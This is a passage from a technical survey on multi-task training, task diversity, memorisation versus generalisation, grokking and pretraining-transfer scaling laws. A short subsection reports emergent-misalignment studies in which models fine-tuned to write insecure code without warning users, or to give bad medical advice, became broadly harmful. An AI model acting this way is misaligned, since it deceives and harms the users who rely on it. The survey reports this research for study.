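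Earlier theory treated the tasks as random draws from a pool. Du and colleagues explain that with $T$ tasks, this assumption alone leaves a worst-case error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, however many examples each task has, because a random set of tasks can miss something the next task requires. The newer bounds avoid this error by assuming that the source tasks cover what the target task requires, which a developer usually cannot check in advance.

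But covering the target's features requires much less than covering everything. Ten features require at least ten tasks, and ten tasks are enough if their weights point in sufficiently different directions and each has plenty of examples.

### Six tasks in less time than one

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, found a benefit of training on many tasks that a shortage of examples cannot explain. They trained small transformers on sequences of inputs paired with the outputs of a hidden function. The model had to predict each output from the pairs before it. Each sequence used a new function, so the model could not store one function in its parameters and had to infer it from the examples, an ability called in-context learning.

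On tasks like these, the loss typically stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. Kim and colleagues trained models on combinations of one to six classes of function and measured how long this plateau lasted for each class. Four of the six classes produced numbers, such as a weighted sum of the ten inputs (linear regression), and the other two were sparse parities of 2 or 3 out of ten bits. Every batch contained 64 sequences, divided equally among the classes, so adding a class left fewer sequences for each of the others.

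The table gives the average number of training steps before the model left the plateau on four of the classes.

| Classes trained together | Parity of 2 bits | Parity of 3 bits | Linear regression | Quadratic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 1,000,000 | over 1,000,000 | 35,600 | 17,100 |
| 2 | 26,500 | 60,300 | 13,800 | 9,900 |
| 3 | 6,600 | 9,600 | 4,800 | 5,100 |
| 6 | 2,300 | 3,200 | 1,900 | 2,400 |

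The 2-bit parity task has only 45 possible pairs of positions, yet a model trained on it alone learned nothing useful from 64 million sequences. A model trained on the mixture of six task classes began to improve at parity after about 25,000 parity sequences.

Unlike in the linear example, the total amount of training fell too, so training on all six classes was better even if the only goal was to learn linear regression. A model trained only on linear regression needed about 2.3 million sequences to leave the plateau. With the six-class mixture, it left the plateau on linear regression after about 122,000 sequences, about 20,000 of which were linear.

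The model trained on the mixture got past all six plateaus within 3,200 steps, while the easiest class took 9,700 steps when trained alone. The speedup therefore can't be explained just by the model learning the easiest class first and that helping it learn the others. Kim and colleagues also saw shorter plateaus when one task made up half of the batch, and with two other network designs, Mamba and Hyena.

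The same effect appeared with English words. The model was given five examples in which one word had been picked out of four, always from the same position, and had to pick the word in that position from a new set. When trained on this task alone, it was still on the plateau after 180,000 steps. When the training also included a version with two words, the plateau ended after 3,200 steps. The two-word version is an easier form of the same task, so this resembles the benefit of easy examples described earlier. However, the plateau also shortened when the other task was to add up the lengths of four words, which is not an easier form of picking one.

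### What the tasks have in common

Kim and colleagues found that during the plateau, the models learn to recognise which class of function a sequence comes from and give the best answer possible without identifying the particular function. On the 2-bit parity task, this answer is right about 55% of the time. At this stage, the models have not learned how to use the examples to identify the function.

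Kim and colleagues propose that all the tasks share some structure, that the plateau occurs because this structure is hard to learn, and that seeing it in several tasks makes it easier to learn. They tested the first two claims by training a model on one task until it left the plateau, then switching it to another. The plateau on the new task was shorter than when training started from scratch.

The evidence for the third claim comes from a simpler network with several outputs, all computed from the same hidden features. The plateau was much shorter when the outputs' weights came from different distributions rather than a single one. This supports the idea that variety itself speeds up learning, though only in a toy model.

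They could not identify the shared structure. They tested one obvious candidate, the induction head, which is a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Training a model first on a retrieval task that such a circuit solves did not significantly shorten the later plateaus.

The benefit is not always mutual. One task used sequences produced by a random automaton, a simple machine that moves between states according to fixed rules. Training on it together with the other tasks shortened their plateaus but not its own. Perhaps the automaton task requires the structure the tasks share plus something harder that the others do not teach. The mixture would not help a developer who wanted only the automaton skill, so Kim and colleagues rightly call their finding a general tendency. They suggest that the variety of natural language speeds up the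 training of large models in the same way, but they did not test this.

### A proof for two-layer networks

*Provable Multi-Task Representation Learning by Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Collins, Hassani and colleagues, 2023) proves that gradient training on many tasks can find the features they share. In the paper's model, the label of a $d$-dimensional input depends only on whether each of $r$ hidden features is positive or negative. Each task has its own rule for turning this pattern of signs into a binary label. The tasks share the network's hidden layer but have separate output weights.

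Two inputs with the same pattern get the same label on every task. For task diversity, the proof assumes that two inputs whose patterns differ at all get the same label on a randomly chosen task with probability one half. Two inputs might therefore share a label on a single task by coincidence, but if they keep sharing labels across many tasks, they almost certainly have the same pattern.

Training uses this in two gradient steps. The first fits each task's output weights. The second pushes the hidden layer toward responding similarly to inputs that tend to share labels, which preserves its response to the $r$ relevant features and nearly removes its response to everything else.

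Collins and colleagues compare training on many tasks with training on the single parity task that uses all $r$ features. According to earlier results, gradient methods need at least about $d^r$ samples for that single task. Training on many tasks and then adapting to a new one takes about $d^3$ samples in total, so the exponent no longer depends on the number of features.

The comparison leaves out a factor of roughly $e^{r^5}$ in the number of samples that the $d^3$ result requires. The result also requires $d$ to be at least about as large as this factor, which is far beyond any practical size for ten features. It shows how the number of samples needed grows with $d$ when $r$ is fixed, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of that number.

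A weaker guarantee, that the hidden layer responds mainly to the right features, has much milder conditions. It needs about $4^r d^2$ samples, which for $r=10$ and $d=10{,}000$ is about $10^{14}$, compared with $10^{40}$ for the single parity. But the samples must come from around $10^{11}$ tasks. A small simulation with $d=32$ and $r=3$ gave more encouraging results. When Collins and colleagues divided a fixed number of samples among more tasks, the network's features became more accurate.

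Some tasks in a mixture of parities are parts of the full parity, so that case overlaps with the composite problem described earlier. But the proof also holds for tasks that each label the patterns at random, where no task is built from the others.

### Shared structure that nobody can exploit

Even when tasks share a small representation, learning them together can be harder than learning one of them. Bairaktari and colleagues constructed an example using secret sharing, a cryptographic technique that splits a message into pieces so that no one can learn anything about it without having all of them.

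In each task, the label for most inputs depends on a few positions in the input. A small fraction of the inputs instead reveal bits of a message that lists those positions. With enough data from one task, a learner can collect the whole message and find the positions. If the same amount of data is spread across many tasks, no task supplies all the bits of its message. The learner cannot combine bits from different tasks, because each task scrambles its message with different random numbers.

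A learner with unlimited time could still find the relevant positions by trying every possible set. With a million input positions, four of them relevant, this would take on the order of 80 examples in total, ignoring constants. Any fast method would need on the order of 32,000, assuming the best known algorithms for sparse parity cannot be improved, which nobody has proved.

The example shows that dividing a fixed amount of data among more tasks can remove what made one of them easy. Real tasks do not contain encrypted answers, though, so it does little to show how often this happens. Bairaktari and colleagues also give a fast method for learning many linear classifiers together that works as long as no input falls too close to the boundary between classes.

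### When tasks interfere

A little calculus shows how one task can help or harm another during training. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of two tasks' losses with respect to the parameters they share. A small step of size $\eta$ that tries to reduce the sum of the losses changes the loss on task 1 by about

$$-\eta\left(\|g_1\|^2+g_1\cdot g_2\right)$$

If $g_1\cdot g_2$ is positive, the step for task 2 also helps task 1. If it is negative, the step for task 2 slows progress on task 1, and if it is below $-\|g_1\|^2$, the combined step makes task 1 worse.

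In 1991, Jacobs and colleagues warned that training one network on different subtasks generally causes "strong interference effects". *One Network Fits All?* (Agarwala, Das and colleagues, 2021) quotes this warning, but proves that unrelated tasks need not make learning fundamentally harder for a very wide two-layer network. If each task's inputs form a clearly separate cluster, the data required grows with the sum of what the tasks would need separately. The formal statement multiplies this sum by a polynomial in the number of tasks, so joint training could still require considerably more data than separate training.

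The amount of training data needed rises steeply when it is hard to tell which task applies. If the network has to follow a decision tree with $h$ yes-or-no choices, each based on one of $d$ attributes, the data required grows as about $d^h$, and Agarwala and colleagues prove that this rate cannot be improved. With ten choices and ten attributes, there are 1,024 tasks and the formula gives ten billion samples, or about ten million per task, even if each task is easy on its own. These results are for very wide networks, which have room for every task, so they may not hold for small networks in which tasks compete for parameters.

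Identifying the task is also the main difficulty in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026). Their transformers predict sequences in which each number is a weighted sum of the two before it, taken modulo 127. With both weights equal to 1, for example, the sequence might begin 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. A two-layer model learned ten rules together when a tag told it which weights to use at each step, but only two when it had to infer the rule from the sequence.

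The amount of data from the other rule also mattered, and a small amount of unrelated data could be worse than either none or a lot. The model generalised on one rule when it trained on 30% of that rule's possible examples alone, but failed when the researchers added 5% of another rule's examples. On the second rule, the model failed when it trained on 30% of that rule's examples alone, but succeeded when they added 50% of the first rule's examples.

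It is unclear how far this applies to large language models. In the Qwen2.5-Coder comparison described earlier, replacing some of the code with text and mathematics lowered the coding average only slightly, which suggests at most mild interference. Part of the drop may come from training on less code.

### All together or one at a time

Changing the order of training can overcome some interference. When Chen and colleagues trained models on several hidden rules at once, the models learned at most three or four (the paper gives both figures), even when the researchers made them deeper or wider. The researchers then started with two rules and added another whenever accuracy on new sequences reached 95%. This way, a two-layer model learned five rules, and a four-layer model learned all ten that the researchers tried.

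In a harder version with some numbers hidden, joint training on two rules did not succeed within 1,200 passes through the data. Starting with one rule and adding the second later raised accuracy on both above 98%. Accuracy on the first rule dropped when the second was added, then recovered as training continued. Training on both rules with every number visible before hiding some also worked.

Kim and colleagues' results favour joint training instead. In their task-switching experiments, the first stage alone took 7,000 to 19,000 steps on the regression tasks, whereas the model trained on the six-class mixture got past every plateau within 3,200 steps.

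The difference may come from what a model must learn for each extra task. Every class in Kim and colleagues' mixture contains many possible functions, so learning to use the examples helps with all of them. Chen and colleagues' models have a short, fixed list of rules to learn, and each new rule is one more to tell apart from the others. This explanation is a guess, and it depends on whether such models learn one general method or a separate method for each rule.

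Chen and colleagues kept every earlier rule in the data as they added new ones, so their staged schedule changed when training on each task began, but the final dataset still covered all the tasks.

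## When a network learns one general rule and when many narrow ones

A network trained on a hundred tasks can learn a separate solution for each task or a single procedure that covers them all. Both may fit the training data equally well, but only the separate solutions would be easy to split up. These are the same two possibilities described earlier for a general model, at a scale small enough to test.

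### Knowing the list or knowing the method

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, ran the original test with small transformers. The transformers did in-context linear regression, as in Kim and colleagues' experiments, with inputs $x$ of eight numbers each and outputs $y=w^\top x+\text{noise}$. The hidden weights $w$ came from a fixed list of $M$ vectors, drawn at random before training, and each vector counts as one task. The inputs and noise were always new, so only the list was useful to memorise.

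A predictor that knows the list should give each vector on it a share $p_i$, according to how well that vector explains the pairs so far, and then take the weighted average:

$$\hat w_{\text{list}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)\top}x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in the main experiments. The alternative is ridge regression, a textbook method that needs no list. It treats every vector as possible and small ones as more likely:

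$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

The rows of $X$ are the earlier inputs, and $y$ holds their outputs.

Suppose, for example, that each input is a single number, the list contains only the slopes 1 and −1, and the first example is $x=1$ with no noise. If the true slope is 1, the list method estimates 0.999 and ridge regression estimates 0.8. If the true slope is 2, which is not on the list, the list method estimates 1 and ridge regression estimates 1.6. After ten such examples with the true slope still 2, ridge regression estimates 1.95 and the list method still estimates 1.

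With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer closely matched the list method, doing very well on the listed tasks and poorly on new ones. As the list grew, the transformer's predictions moved towards those of ridge regression.

To find where the switch happens, Raventós and colleagues kept each list of tasks fixed and increased the number of training sequences. With shorter lists, more data moved the model towards the list method. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the effect reversed and more data moved the model towards ridge regression, even though memorising the list would have given a lower training loss. At 32,768 tasks, the model saw each task in about 3,900 sequences, so it wasn't short of examples.

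The threshold was roughly 16,000 tasks for inputs of 8 numbers, 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. This growth is modest compared with that of the number of vectors needed to cover the whole space, which rises exponentially. A smaller transformer switched earlier, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

A simple blurring of the list in memory cannot explain the transformer's success on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing each listed vector with a cloud, using the cloud size that gave the best results on new tasks. The transformer still outperformed this blurred list on those tasks.

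### What a general solution saves

Research on *grokking* offers one proposed explanation for why a network would pass up a solution with a lower training loss. In grokking, a network first gets every training example right while failing on new ones, then much later becomes accurate on the new ones too. Researchers often study it with modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A network can get the training sums right either by memorising them or by learning a general rule for adding.

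Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the switch to the cost of each solution in weights. Their training minimises

$$L_{\text{data}}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

where the second term, called weight decay, penalises large parameters. A circuit is more efficient if it produces equally confident answers with smaller parameters. Grokking then requires a general circuit that is more efficient than memorising but slower to learn. The network memorises first, and weight decay gradually shifts its weights towards the general circuit. In a simple simulation, making the general circuit less efficient meant that it never took over, and letting both circuits learn at the same speed removed the delay.

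Memorising requires larger weights as the number of examples grows, while a general procedure for adding works for any number of sums without larger weights. There should therefore be a critical dataset size above which the general procedure needs smaller weights than memorising does. Varma and colleagues predicted, and then observed, that a network that had already generalised would go back to memorising if it continued training on a much smaller dataset. Near the critical size, they found networks that only partly generalised, including one with 83% accuracy on new examples.

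A simplified version of this argument covers tasks as well as examples. Suppose that storing one task adds $c$ to the squared size of the weights, that a general solution adds $g$ in total, and that memorising gives a training loss lower by $\Delta L$. With $M$ tasks stored in separate parameters, the general solution has the lower total when

$$M>\frac{1}{c}\left(g+\frac{2\,\Delta L}{\alpha}\right)$$

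If both solutions fit the data equally well, $\Delta L$ is zero and the threshold does not depend on the strength of weight decay. Varma and colleagues predict the same for their critical dataset size. In the regression experiment, memorising fits the data better, so stronger weight decay should lower the threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that it does.

But the formula also wrongly implies that a network without weight decay should always memorise. The regression models switched to the general solution without weight decay, and Raventós and colleagues suspect that training is inherently biased towards simple solutions.

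### The dispute over weights

Later results on grokking differ on how much the size of the weights matters. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that holding the overall size of the weights at different levels changes how long a network takes to generalise. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), 14 of 20 closely tracked runs generalised after a delay, and in all 14 the weights were smaller when the network generalised than when it had memorised the data.

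Other results suggest the opposite. The networks in *When Data Falls Short* (2025) learned modular arithmetic without weight decay while their weights grew, and *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites an earlier case. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026), an extra training signal based on the task's true structure made one network generalise 2.75 times sooner and also enlarged its weights. When the experimenters imposed the same weight sizes without the signal, none of 15 runs generalised.

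This is good evidence that networks can generalise without their weights shrinking. It is weaker evidence against the broader idea that a general solution needs less weight than memorising does to give equally confident answers, because that can be true even if the network's weights grow overall.

### A solution that wins early and loses later

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, measure cost differently. They write each solution as a computer program with its data and take the size of the compressed file. The memorising program has to include the list of tasks, so its file grows with the list. After $N$ training steps, their formula for which solution the network favours is

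$$\log\frac{P(\text{memorising})}{P(\text{general})}=\gamma N^{1-a}\,\Delta L-\Delta C$$

where $\Delta L$ is again how much better memorising fits the training data, and $\Delta C$ is how much more complex it is. The formula has three adjustable numbers, which are $\gamma$, $a$ and an exponent inside $\Delta C$. With these fitted, it predicted the behaviour of small transformers closely on regression, on classification and on estimating the mix of balls in an urn.

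Early in training, $N$ is small and the complexity term dominates, so the general solution comes first. As evidence accumulates, memorising can take over, and the model then loses its ability to handle new tasks. Grokking networks memorise first and generalise later, probably because memorising is different for them. They see the same examples repeatedly and can store the answers, whereas these transformers always get new sequences, so to memorise they have to store whole tasks and learn to recognise them.

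The formula also suggests that Raventós and colleagues' threshold may not be permanent. Setting the two terms equal gives the number of steps at which memorising takes over:

$$N^*=\left(\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-a)}$$

This is finite whenever memorising fits even slightly better. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw models drift slowly towards memorising even with many tasks. They say this contradicts Raventós and colleagues' claim that such models only get closer to the general solution. Raventós and colleagues had trained their smaller model four times as long and found the threshold unchanged, but that doesn't settle the question, because the drift could be even slower.

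In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, wider networks memorised more, as if they had a weaker bias towards simple solutions. Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging their small transformer raised the number of pretraining tasks it needed to learn the general rule, but widening their larger one made no difference.

### A race between circuits

The resources each solution requires don't always determine which one a network learns. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The general solution is to look up what followed earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence. The memorising solution is to identify which chain produced the sequence and recall its probabilities.

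The switch came at about 94 chains, and near that number, whether the network switched depended on its random starting point. Gibson and colleagues explain this by saying that whichever circuit predicts better early on gets most of the further training. To test this, they slowed the general circuit's learning without changing the network's design, and the threshold roughly doubled. Making memorising easier by giving the network the identity of each chain raised the threshold about tenfold.

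A network that reached the general solution could still memorise the chains later. Gibson and colleagues estimate that this becomes impossible at about 7,000 chains, when the network can no longer store them all. They extrapolated this figure from how long memorising took with fewer chains, so it is less certain than the first threshold.

They also traced the memorising circuit and found that the chains shared parts of the network rather than each having a separate solution. One part turned the sequence into a vector identifying the chain, and another used that vector and the current state to make a prediction. When they replaced one chain's vector with another's, the model predicted according to the second chain. Deleting one chain from such a network would mean editing parts that all the others use, so memorised tasks are not automatically easy to remove.

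### General solutions in separate circuits

The reverse also happens. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on two tasks, copying the first letter of a string or the last. Four solved examples showed which task applied. In the balanced curriculum, each task made up half the data throughout. In the imbalanced curriculum, one task made up 90% of the data at first, and the proportions gradually became equal.

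The table gives the number of models that learned to do both tasks on new strings.

| Training data | Balanced | Imbalanced |
|---|---|---|
| The same 20,000 sequences repeated | 22 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| 20,000 new sequences in every pass | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Even with new sequences in every pass, and so nothing fixed to memorise, the balanced models didn't find the general solution within 120 passes. They might have found it with more training, but the imbalanced models had the same amount.

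This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that equal mixtures of tasks speed up learning. The results may differ because these two tasks compete for the same answer. Choosing between the first and last letter at random is right half the time, and the balanced models quickly reached that accuracy. A model that has already learned to copy the last letter only has to learn when not to.

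The imbalanced models also kept the two tasks more separate. When Bruijns and colleagues disabled the attention step in the second layer, accuracy at copying the first letter fell to 2%, while accuracy at copying the last letter stayed at 99%. In the balanced models that had learned both tasks, the same change reduced accuracy on the two tasks to 52% and 43%. The separation was partial, because the imbalanced models' attention step could still copy the last letter when the rest of the network did not.

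Separate circuits made later training more precise. When Bruijns and colleagues fine-tuned the models to refuse one task, the balanced models at first refused the other task too, then recovered, while the imbalanced models rarely refused it. So a network can work out the right rule on new inputs and still keep its skills in parts that developers can change one at a time. The order in which it learned those skills seems to matter as much as how general they are.

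### More examples or more kinds of task

The regression and Markov-chain experiments vary the number of tasks but not how different the tasks are. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) used a more varied set in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*. In each problem, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must apply the transformation they share to another grid. Problems with the same transformation form a family, and a generator can produce as many problems in each family as needed.

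They fine-tuned three pretrained language models. In one experiment, they kept the number of families at 200 and raised the number of examples per family from 10 to 100. Overall accuracy rose, but accuracy on some families stayed near zero, and on others it fell. In another, they kept 50 examples per family and raised the number of families from 60 to 193. On 50 families present in every training set, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 51.6% for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and by about 6 percentage points for each of the other two models.

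The second result suggests that training on some families helps with others, since the number of examples of the tested families did not change. But the total amount of training data more than tripled, which may account for part of the gain. And because the test used only families seen in training, it cannot show a threshold like the one in the regression experiments, beyond which models solve new tasks.

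The models do seem to have learned narrow skills. After training on small grids, Qwen3 solved 68.5% of problems on small grids but only 24.3% on large grids that used the same transformations. Training on large grids transferred better, with scores of 65% on large grids and 51.4% on small ones. No model exceeded 3.5% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, which were both new to the models and harder. The models are small, and Nishat and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so the result is weak evidence about what broader or larger-scale training would produce.

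### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. If a model's skills and habits were separate, training it on one narrow task should not have changed those other answers.

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues tried to train a model that gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves normally. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the model harmful more broadly, so they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. The broad change also fitted the training data better for the same amount of change in the parameters. The efficiency account therefore applies to a pretrained model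 too, since learning to give harmful advice in general takes a smaller change to the parameters than learning to give it only about medicine.

These findings suggest that a model's general disposition towards its users is shared across subjects. They don't show that its knowledge of medicine and its knowledge of code also share mechanisms. A developer might be able to remove the knowledge of one subject but have trouble separating out the disposition.

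### Which conditions favour which outcome

A network is more likely to learn a general solution when the number of related tasks is large relative to what it can store. This is the best-established condition, because it holds for small transformers on several kinds of artificial task. Nobody has found the threshold at which this happens for text. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide web text into tasks, let alone count them.

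Networks are more likely to memorise when they have more capacity, train on few tasks, or train for longer on the same tasks. Today's language models have enormous capacity and might hold many narrow solutions, but they also train on far more tasks than any of these experiments included. The toy results don't show which effect is stronger.

Most of the evidence that training order affects how separate the skills are comes from two-layer networks trained on two tasks. Bruijns and colleagues found a related effect in a four-layer network trained on an artificial language, but they say it is not yet clear whether the effect appears in larger models.

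The fine-tuning experiments are the most direct evidence from real language models that training tends to produce general solutions when they are easy to learn. Those experiments started from models already shaped by broad pretraining, so a broad change may have been easy only because it could reuse something learned in pretraining.

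## How much broad pretraining adds to a narrow task

How much broad pretraining helps with a narrow skill depends on how much data the developer has for that skill. To measure the benefit, researchers train two networks of the same size on the same data for the skill, one from scratch and one after broad pretraining. The pretrained network usually ends with the lower loss. The researchers then estimate how much more of that data the network trained from scratch would have needed to match it.

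Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used this method at OpenAI to find out how much pretraining on English text helps a model learn Python. They pretrained models on 24 billion characters of web pages, Wikipedia and books, then fine-tuned them on Python from public GitHub repositories, varying the amount of Python and the model size. The models were far smaller than today's, so the exact constants are mostly of historical interest.

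### Pretraining counted in characters of Python

Let $D_F$ be the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and $N$ the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode vocabulary and position. The *effective data transferred*, $D_T$, is the additional Python that a network of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues found that

$$D_T=k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta},\qquad k=1.9\times10^4,\quad \alpha=0.18,\quad \beta=0.38$$

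The formula applies only when Python data is scarce, defined as at most a tenth of what a model of a given size would need to come within about 1% of its best possible loss.

For a model with 40 million parameters, it gives these values:

| Python for fine-tuning (characters) | Extra Python that pretraining replaces | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 72 |
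| 30 million | 326 million | 11 |

The paper also reports a ratio of about 1,000 for the first case, read directly from the loss curves, so the formula can be wrong by a factor of two.

The ratio falls because $\alpha$ is well below 1. Ten times as much Python data raises the amount transferred by only about half, so the ratio falls by a factor of 6.6. This is likely because a model learns only a limited set of things from text that are useful for Python, and it would learn most of them from a large Python dataset anyway.

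Larger models benefit more from pretraining. Increasing the parameter count tenfold raises $D_T$ by a factor of 2.4, about as much as increasing the Python data a hundredfold. When Python data was scarce, networks trained from scratch soon stopped improving with size, while pretrained networks kept improving.

Text is still a poor substitute for Python. In the first row of the table, 24 billion characters of text replace 142 million characters of Python, or about 170 characters of text for each character of Python. When half the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, the estimated value of pretraining rose only about tenfold for a model that had seen no Python. Hernandez and colleagues took this as a reason to train entirely on the target distribution where possible.

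Web text contains some Python, which might have explained the whole benefit of pretraining on it. To check, the researchers added a known amount of Python to the text, 0.3% of the total, which was about as much Python as pretraining on the text seemed to replace. If the Python already in the text had been responsible, this should have doubled the effective data. The effective data instead increased 4.5 times, so they concluded that most of the benefit came from the text itself.

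They measured transfer only to Python and did not know whether the same kind of formula would fit other targets. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) covers several pairs of datasets. It models the loss directly, without converting it into an amount of data.

### When pretraining gets in the way

When trained on more than 100 million characters of Python, the smallest models, with 1 million parameters, reached a lower loss from scratch than after pretraining on text. Small pretrained models did not catch up with those trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times the data that a model of their size could make good use of.

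Pretraining can leave the parameters where fine-tuning has trouble moving them to the best solution for Python, an effect Hernandez and colleagues call *ossification*. The effective data transferred is then negative, because a network starting from random parameters would need less Python to reach the same loss.

It is unclear how general the problem is. Hernandez and colleagues used training settings chosen for text, and they say that better settings might have fixed it and that large models might behave differently. Still, these runs show that broad pretraining can hurt performance.

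### Mixing the narrow data in from the start

Hernandez and colleagues pretrained their models on text and then fine-tuned them on Python. Experiments published in March 2026 tested whether a small domain dataset helps more if some of it is also used in pretraining.

The experimenters pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens each, most of them general web text. They used three domain datasets of about 300 million tokens each: music written out in symbols, chemistry, and mathematical proofs. The domain data made up 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2% or 5% of a model's pretraining tokens. At 5%, the model went through the domain dataset about 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the same domain data and stopped when the loss on held-out domain text began to rise.

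Mixing gave better results than saving the domain data for fine-tuning in all three domains. The table compares the two approaches.

| Domain | Loss after fine-tuning | Pretraining needed for the same loss | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% lower | 57% | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% lower | 64% | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% lower | 71% | 23% |

Matching even these small reductions in loss without mixing would take far more pretraining, because loss falls very slowly with more training. The last column compares the 1-billion-parameter model with a model three times its size that was trained on no domain data until fine-tuning. The smaller model beat the larger one only on proofs. Mixing also raised scores on multiple-choice tests, by up to 6 percentage points in mathematics and 4 in music theory.

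The advantage seems to come from less overfitting. A model fine-tuned on domain data alone started to do worse on new domain text after about five passes. When domain text was mixed into pretraining as a small part of each batch, the model could go through it dozens of times with less memorisation. That model then needed less fine-tuning, so it also forgot less of its general knowledge. Adding general text to the fine-tuning stage helped the model pretrained without domain text but did not close the gap.

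Repetition does catch up with the model eventually. The experimenters describe the loss on new domain text after $T$ tokens of pretraining as the training loss plus a gap that grows with repetition:

$$L(T)=\underbrace{A\,T^{-p}+C}_{\text{training loss}}+\underbrace{G\,T^{q}}_{\text{gap}}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are positive, and everything except $A$ depends on the share of domain data. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point after which more pretraining on the same mixture makes the model worse at the domain:

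$$T^*=\left(\frac{pA}{qG}\right)^{1/(p+q)}$$

A larger share of domain data speeds up learning but makes overfitting start sooner. On music, a 10% share was best for runs under 30 billion tokens, but the model began to overfit between 50 and 70 billion. Beyond about 240 billion tokens, a 2% share was best. With only 30 million tokens of music, it was better to add them in the last tenth of pretraining, and with 3 million even that caused too much overfitting.

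The benefit was larger when the general data contained little of the target domain. In an experiment on English-to-Japanese translation, mixing translated pairs into pretraining lowered the loss by about 2% when a tenth of the other text was Japanese, and by about 5% when only a thousandth was.

A developer therefore doesn't have to choose between broad pretraining and narrow training. But the best mixtures were still at least 90% general text, and the experimenters did not try training on domain data alone. The developer also has to pay for pretraining. The experimenters estimate that a small model made this way becomes cheaper than a fine-tuned model three times its size after processing about a trillion tokens in use.

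### Dividing the budget among sixteen specialists

A company that wants several specialist models can share one broad pretraining stage among them. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) asked how long that stage should be. They sorted a large web dataset into 16 clusters of similar documents, trained one model on the whole dataset, then trained 16 copies of it, each on a different cluster. When the system is in use, a router sends each document to the specialist whose cluster best matches the document's opening.

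If the shared stage uses $D$ tokens and each of $K$ specialists then gets $D'$ tokens, the total is $D+KD'$. With $K=16$, a token in the shared stage helps all 16 specialists but a token used after the split helps only one, so splitting becomes the better use of tokens when a token from a specialist's own domain lowers its loss more than 16 times as much as a broad token would.

In an artificial task, Seto and colleagues trained small transformers to memorise two phone books of 80,000 entries each. When the books were identical, a longer shared stage was always better. When the books had half their entries or none in common, and training time was limited, accuracy was highest with 20% to 40% of the training budget in the shared stage. A longer shared stage lowered accuracy because one small model could not hold both books.

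For language models, they fitted this law to the loss on domain $k$:

$$L=E_0+E_\Delta+\frac{A}{D_k^{\alpha_1}+c\,D^{\alpha_2}}+\frac{B}{N^{\kappa}}$$

$$E_\Delta=\frac{E_p}{\big(1+(N/N_s)^{\gamma_1}\big)\big(1+(D_k/D_s)^{\gamma_2}\big)}$$

$D_k$ is the number of tokens from that domain in the specialist stage, $N$ is the number of parameters, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Broad and domain tokens both reduce the term with $A$, by amounts that depend on $c$ and the exponents. $E_\Delta$ is a penalty for not specialising, which shrinks as the model gets larger or trains on more domain data. When fitted to models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, the law predicted the losses of 2.7-billion-parameter models with an average error of 0.012.

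As the total budget grows, the best shared stage gets longer in tokens but is a smaller share of the budget. For 1.3-billion-parameter models and 720 billion tokens, the best split under the law was 340 billion tokens (47%) for the shared stage and about 24 billion for each specialist. Compared with a single model of the same size trained on all 720 billion tokens, the specialists had about 9% lower perplexity on average across five kinds of specialised text. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among.) The improvement was 16% on legal opinions and 9% on GitHub code.

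Seto and colleagues also claim, in a figure caption, that standard pretraining needs up to 50 times as much data to match the loss of optimally split models at large budgets. This comparison holds each model's size fixed. In the fitted law, a general model has $D_k=0$, so part of the penalty remains however long it trains, which puts a floor under its loss. No amount of broad data can bring the general model to a specialist loss below that floor, and matching one just above it can require an enormous multiple of the specialists' data. Seto and colleagues included the floor because a model of limited size cannot learn everything.

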